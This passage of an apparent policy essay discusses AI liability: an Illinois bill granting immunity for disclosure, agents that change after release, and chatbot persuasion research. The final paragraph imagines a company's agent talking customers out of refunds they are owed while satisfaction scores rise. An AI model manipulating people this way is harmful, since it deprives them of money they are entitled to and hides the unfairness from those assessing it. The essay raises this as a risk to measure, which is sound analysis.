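Companies may also disclose information in return for legal protection. A bill in Illinois, SB 3444, would shield an AI developer from liability for certain "critical harms" if it hadn't caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report (Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026)). These harms include the death or serious injury of at least 100 people and property damage of at least $1 billion. Developers could still be sued over smaller harms. OpenAI supported the bill, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). A federal proposal from 2025, the RISE Act, also offered protection from lawsuits in return for disclosure, VentureBeat reported.

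Such a trade is defensible because a developer that fears ruinous lawsuits may publish as little as possible. But the public benefits only if someone reads the reports and can act on them.

The favourable reading is more convincing when a measure costs the company more as its agent gets worse. Automatic refunds meet this condition, and so does a right to human review if the reviewer often overturns the agent's decision. Publishing a report in exchange for immunity does not, because a company with a dangerous model could earn the same protection as one with a safe model.

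### Where the comparison with earlier machines may fail

A cash machine does one job, so it is fairly easy to say who benefits from it and who bears its errors. This is harder for AI agents because they can do many jobs. A landlord's AI agent might order paint in the morning and reject a tenant in the afternoon, which moves it from the first row of the table to the third without any change in its software. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that the most capable general-purpose models can be dangerous because of what they can do, whatever their intended use. If that is right, sorting agents by use could miss the largest risks.

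Agents also change after release. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* notes that a chatbot that is safe at launch may later become harmful. Developers can replace the model behind an agent or give it new tools, and the user may not notice. Carmakers update their software too, but a robotaxi's task is still driving, while new tools can let an agent do new kinds of tasks. People who have used an agent for a year may therefore trust it because of their experience with an earlier version, and an evaluator's test results may no longer apply.

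Persuasion is the difference with the least precedent, because earlier machines couldn't argue with their users. In a 2024 study of 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand found that a short conversation with an AI chatbot reduced their belief by about 20 percent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. The chatbot was arguing for the truth, but a company could use the same ability to talk customers out of refunds they were owed. Complaints would then fall and satisfaction scores might rise, so a researcher studying whether the agent treated people fairly would have to check their bills as well as ask them how the call went.
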